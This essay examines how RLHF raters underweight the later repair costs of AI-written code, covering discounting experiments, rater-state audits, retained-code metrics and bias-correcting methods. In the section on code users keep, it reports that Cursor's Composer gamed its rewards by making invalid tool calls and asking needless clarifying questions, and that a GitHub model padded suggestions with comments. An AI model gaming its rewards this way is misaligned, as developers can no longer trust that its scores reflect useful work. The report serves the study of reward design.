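In the first row, w drops when the correction moves from today to next week and then stays about the same, which fits a β of about 0.85. The third row has no such drop, so these raters show no present bias about another person's work. They count only 70% of that work even when it is due immediately, so delay cannot explain the discount.

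The effect of telling raters about the repair appears in the eight-week column. Raters who do the repair themselves have a w of 0.50 if they aren't told about it and 0.86 if they are, so without being told they foresee about 58% of it. The figure is almost the same when someone else does the repair (0.41/0.71). For a user who maintains her own code, removing present bias alone would raise w from 0.50 to about 0.58, while telling her about the repair would raise it to 0.86. Both explanations would be partly right, but poor foresight would matter more than present bias.

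With 400 independent choices per cell, the standard error of w is between 0.02 and 0.03, which is small enough to detect a β of 0.85. Repeated choices by one rater would not be independent, so the experimenter would need more than 400 per cell.

The design matches the situation of a user who hands code to a colleague. To match an annotator's situation, another group would choose for a stranger who gets both the saved time and the correction. An annotator who cared only mildly about the stranger, but equally about all the stranger's minutes, would have a w of 1 but choose less reliably. The experimenter would therefore have to estimate θ separately for that group.

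Dropout is a risk in the six-month condition, even though raters submit their ratings on the first day. A rater who expects to quit before the correction is due has no reason to consider it when she rates, so the final payment must be large enough to keep her in the experiment.

### Matching, choice lists and time budgets

Economists rarely rely on single choices like these because each one gives little information. In a matching task, the rater would instead say how many minutes of later correction would make A and B equally good. A saves 24 more minutes today, so w is 24 divided by her answer. An answer of 24 minutes means w = 1, and 48 minutes means w = 0.5.

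In a choice list, a rater would choose between A and B several times, with A requiring 12, 24, 36, 48 or 60 minutes of later correction. A rater who picks A at 24 minutes but B at 36 has a w between 0.67 and 1. In a time budget, she would decide how many errors to fix today and how many to fix at a later date, with each postponed error taking, say, 1.5 times as long to fix. Varying that ratio across questions, and adding questions in which both dates are in the future, would help separate present bias from ordinary discounting.

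All three methods mention the later correction, so none can measure how much weight raters give to one they have not noticed. Paired choices are the only option for raters who are not told, and they are also the data developers collect. A matching question at the end would be a useful check on the raters who are told.

Wording also affects the answers. According to *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect*, emphasising the relative difference between two amounts changed the discount rates people gave in a matching task, for both gains and losses. In *Task-Based and Questionnaire Measures of Inhibitory Control*, 46 healthy adults gave later rewards a weight of 0.55 when asked about delaying a reward and 0.61 when asked about speeding one up.

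*Building a Bridge into the Future* reports an experiment in which 50 people discounted more steeply when questions gave a delay than when they gave a date. A deadline for answering made discounting steeper still, but only when the question gave a delay. Annotators often work quickly, so this wording may matter more for them. A date such as "on 2 February" may therefore be safer than a delay such as "in eight weeks", and the experimenter should use the same form throughout.

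### Auditing changes in a rater's state

The same rater may also judge differently at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit preference data for this. They define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's state during annotation, caused partly by working conditions. The shift becomes a confound when it affects the recorded preference. They worry most that annotators under prolonged strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance.

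If a fraction f of ratings comes from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes their probability of choosing an answer by δ, the average probability changes by f × δ. (These symbols are separate from the f and δ of the discounting models.) With one fifth of ratings affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, the average changes by 3 points. Near an even split, that changes the Bradley–Terry score difference by about 0.12. For deliveries A and B, lowering w by only 0.02 would have the same effect.

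Training can magnify the change. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps a system near its starting point. When λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

More ratings would not remove a shift that raters share, and they would add less information than the same number of independent ratings. For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the data contain only about as much information as 48 independent observations. Nobody has measured that correlation among annotators who compare AI outputs.

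They make five predictions. Raters should prefer unconditional reassurance more as their exposure to distressing material grows. The trained models should show the pattern most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on those prompts. Affected models should offer more reassurance relative to practical advice, and more often give support instead of a stock refusal when a prompt hints at self-harm. Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private.

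An outsider can audit the models using 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt and measures features such as how early reassurance appears. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B. The pilot would test whether the measures work, not whether strained raters caused any difference. The framework is still a hypothesis, and most evidence of strain comes from content moderators.

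A company could adapt the audit to later repairs by inserting pairs like A and B, with known repair times, into raters' normal work at random moments. If raters chose A more often late in a shift, after adjusting for topic, model version and changes in instructions, their state would be a plausible cause.

Such a drift would not show that raters had become less patient, since tired raters may simply check less. Evidence that bodily states change discounting is weak. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review of experiments on hunger, lost sleep and other kinds of deprivation, found effects ranging from −1.98 to 1.81 standard deviations.

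Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that developers usually test a reward model on ratings they held back from training. If those ratings come from the same raters under the same conditions, the test will miss the bias. It would also miss a discount on later repairs that the raters share.

### Stating the later cost

Telling raters about a repair corrects poor foresight. It may also help raters who already know about the repair but pay it little attention. Psychologists study attention by rewording a choice without adding information. For example, they change "$5 today or $50 in two weeks" to "$5 today and $0 in two weeks, or $0 today and $50 in two weeks". A 2019 review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, found that rewording the rewards reduced discounting in 25 of 26 experiments.

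The size of the effect varies a lot. The table gives it as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. For *Stuck in Time*, d is a rough conversion from the share of variation that wording explained (1.34% for gains and 1.99% for losses). *Opportunity cost neglect* pooled 39 experiments on a broader effect, people's failure to consider what they give up by choosing an option.

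The last column shows what each effect would do to raters who start with a w of 0.5 and choose A 73% of the time. It uses a standard conversion from d to log odds (multiplying by π/√3) and depends on the assumption that results about money apply to ratings.

| Source | Evidence | d | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original explicit-zero experiment | Choices about money | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| *The Beauty of the Zero* | Replications with 2,440 people | 0.52 | 0.66 |
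| *Stuck in Time*, future losses | Choices about money | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| *Stuck in Time*, future gains | Choices about money | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| *Opportunity cost neglect* | 39 experiments with 14,005 people | 0.22 | 0.57 |

On these figures, rewording alone would recover between a seventh and a half of the missing weight. Even that estimate may be too high because of selective reporting. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) describes a reanalysis of research on nudges, small changes in how options are presented, in which the average effect was −0.01 after correction for missing results. Replication Index also warns that such an average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular nudge.

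Telling raters about a repair they didn't know about should have more effect than rewording, because it adds information, but the wording experiments still suggest what to emphasise. *Can asymmetric subjective opportunity cost effect explain impatience in intertemporal choice?* describes a finding by Read, Olivola and Hardisty that people become more patient when the question spells out what they give up later by choosing the sooner option. Spelling out what they give up now by choosing the later option has no effect, presumably because they already see it. For raters, "A: 6 hours of repair in week eight" is probably the essential line, though including "B: 0 hours" keeps the descriptions balanced.

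Training people to be more patient in general is less promising than teaching raters a specific rule for comparing outputs. The Psychonomic Society's *Long shots into the future* reports that 26% of training studies reduced discounting, 16% had mixed results, and 58% found no effect or an increase.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested two such rules on people giving the kind of preferences used to train AI systems. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries, then compared short stretches of its route. Under the "partial return" rule, they were to add up only the points earned within each stretch, which gives everything after it a weight of zero. Under the "regret" rule, they were also to count how good a position the vehicle had reached by the end of the stretch.

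Showing participants the partial return or the regret, or training them to calculate it, brought their choices close to the corresponding rule. Changing only the question significantly shifted choices towards partial return, which ignores the future, but not towards regret, which considers it. A developer who wants raters to consider maintenance may therefore need to teach them how to estimate it.

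Raters also need to know who will deal with the consequences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed that raters' preferences depend on how capable they think an AI agent is, and that simple prompts can change those beliefs. In their example, a short driving route along a cliff edge is best for a perfect driver but dangerous for a poor one. A rater who imagines an expert maintaining delivery A may expect two hours of repair where a novice would need six.

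The main drawback of this remedy is that someone has to know in advance what problems the work will cause later. A wrong warning adds a new error to the ratings.

### Asking again, or asking someone else

A second rating in week eight also addresses poor foresight, because the rater doesn't have to make a forecast. By then the repair is no longer in the future, so the second rating also avoids the present bias that affects ratings made at delivery. Simulated hindsight avoids the wait but depends on the simulator's accuracy.

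Dropout can bias a second rating in either direction. Suppose half of delivery A's users need the six-hour repair, so its average value is 7 hours. If 80% of the users who needed no repair reply but only 40% of those who did, a third of the replies come from users who needed the repair, and A appears to be worth 8 hours. If annoyed users are more eager to complain and the response rates are reversed, A appears to be worth 6 hours. Paying a random sample of users to reply would reduce this bias.

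Late outcomes also have other causes. A library may change, or a colleague may break code that worked when it was delivered, and the user may blame the AI system for the extra work. To account for this, a developer could compare users who received output A with similar users who received output B, preferably after assigning the outputs at random.

Users may also overcorrect, because the time they saved is now in the past. *Stuck in Time* found that people discount past gains and losses too. For example, a delivery that saves 10 hours and later needs 3 hours of repair saves a net 7 hours, compared with 6 for B. If a user in week eight gives past savings a weight of 0.7 but counts the recent repair in full, she values this delivery at 4 hours and B at 4.2, so she wrongly prefers B.

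If raters neglect the repair because somebody else will do it, the developer can ask the person who does it to rate the work. A maintainer has good reason to count the six hours she spends on the repair, but she may not count the ten hours that the original user saved. She would then reject any delivery that caused her extra work, however useful it was. The developer needs both the user's and the maintainer's judgments, preferably in hours so that they can be added.

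A developer could also address the incentive by paying annotators a bonus in week eight if the code they chose needed little repair. Present bias should not weaken the bonus's effect much, since the pooled β for money is 0.938. However, the developer would have to keep track of annotators after a typical six-week contract ends.

### Signals from code that users keep

A developer can observe whether users keep AI-written code instead of asking people to rate it. This can help whatever the reason for the discount, as long as the harm appears during the observation period and leads someone to change the code.

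In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* explained why Copilot relied less on the acceptance rate than before. GitHub had originally optimised Copilot to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, but realised that this could favour short, simple ones. It now also counts the characters that users accept and retain. A new model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub does not say how long a character must survive to count as retained.

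The maker of the code editor Cursor uses a similar measure. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals of unspecified length. The company also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they are satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error message is not.

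Cursor also trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

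Most of this feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. If Cursor waited eight weeks for each result, it could release nearly 270 updates in the meantime. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, though even then the gaps they describe last a few hours.

Composer also learned to get rewards without doing better work. At first, the training system discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. GitHub had a similar problem when an early version of its model padded suggestions with comments. A longer observation period would not by itself prevent this behavior.

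Some users keep code they have never read. According to Cursor data in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month. If nobody reads the code, its survival is weak evidence that anyone approves of it. A user may also leave faulty lines in place and add new code to work around them.

Early changes may also be a poor guide to later maintenance. Daniel Vaughan's blog post *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (2026) summarises a study in which about half of human-written additions survived three days unchanged, but significantly fewer additions by coding agents did. Yet *Not All Agents Are Equal* found no measurable extra maintenance for agents' code over 90 days. A developer who used only the three-day result might penalise agents for quick revisions that are a normal part of working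 with them.

### Inferring values from biased choices

A statistician can leave the ratings as they are and try to work out what raters would have chosen without the bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a method for inferring what hyperbolic discounters prefer from their choices. The method starts with a range of possible people, who differ in what they like, how steeply they discount, how randomly they act, and whether they foresee their own temptation. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which of these people are most plausible, based on how likely each would be to make the observed choices.

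Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A naive discounter would do this because the doughnut becomes more tempting as it gets closer. A sophisticated one might take a longer route to avoid the shop. In another example, an agent chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three, yet a method that allows for time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. Under a model without time inconsistency, the choices implied that it preferred doughnuts. When 120 people judged explanations for similar routes, they also favoured temptation as the explanation.

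The route is informative because it shows the person changing direction. A single rating can't show such a change, so the method would need ratings of the same kind of output at different delays, such as those in the proposed experiment. If that experiment gave a w of 0.5, a developer could subtract the half of the repair that raters left out from the reward model's score. A's score would fall from 7 to 4, below B's 6. This works only if the developer knows both w and the size of each repair. If raters had already counted the repair in full, the same correction would count it one and a half times.

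*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone values. The paper describes a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from that R, because a planner can ignore R and always produce the same behaviour.

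Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out these odd ones, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. Another reverses both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and is equally bad at getting it. This reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

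A user who picks A might value her later hours fully but have a present bias, or she might care only half as much about later hours and choose perfectly. She might even want to waste time but choose poorly for that goal. An observer can't tell which explanation is right from more choices of the same kind, and has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which observation can't supply.

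The proposed experiment also relies on such assumptions. Reading a β of 0.85 as a bias assumes that an hour in week eight should count as much as an hour today, and that the choices of informed raters show what they really want. Most people would probably accept both assumptions, but they are not findings. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the related point that learning people's interests from their behaviour requires either assuming a discount rate or fitting one.

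### Giving suspect ratings less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a correction that does not require a measured discount. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets the weight

σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the threshold at which the weight falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. (Neither symbol has its earlier meaning.) With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this weight multiplies the difference between the two scores.

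Tiffany Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of two data sets, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after ordinary training on these labels, and 67.6% after training with the new weights. The model trained with the new weights did about as well as it had before training on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

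The improvement depended on how well the judge detected each type of bias. The correction improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. No human raters took part. The questions also contained what the judge needed to spot the error, whereas with code it would have to predict a later repair.

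The 73% of raters who choose A show how this can go wrong. Suppose the judge gives each choice of A a weight of 0.05 and each choice of B a weight of 0.95. The best-fitting scores then put B ahead by about 2.6 hours, a little more than its true lead of 2. But unbiased raters would also choose a delivery that saves 10 hours and needs 3 hours of repair over B 73% of the time. If the judge applied the same weights to that comparison, B would again be 2.6 hours ahead, although B is actually an hour worse.

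To avoid this mistake, the judge has to estimate the size of the repair as well as recognise that one is likely. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they defend it for biases that long-running psychological experiments have established. Experiments of that kind have not yet established that raters discount later repairs.
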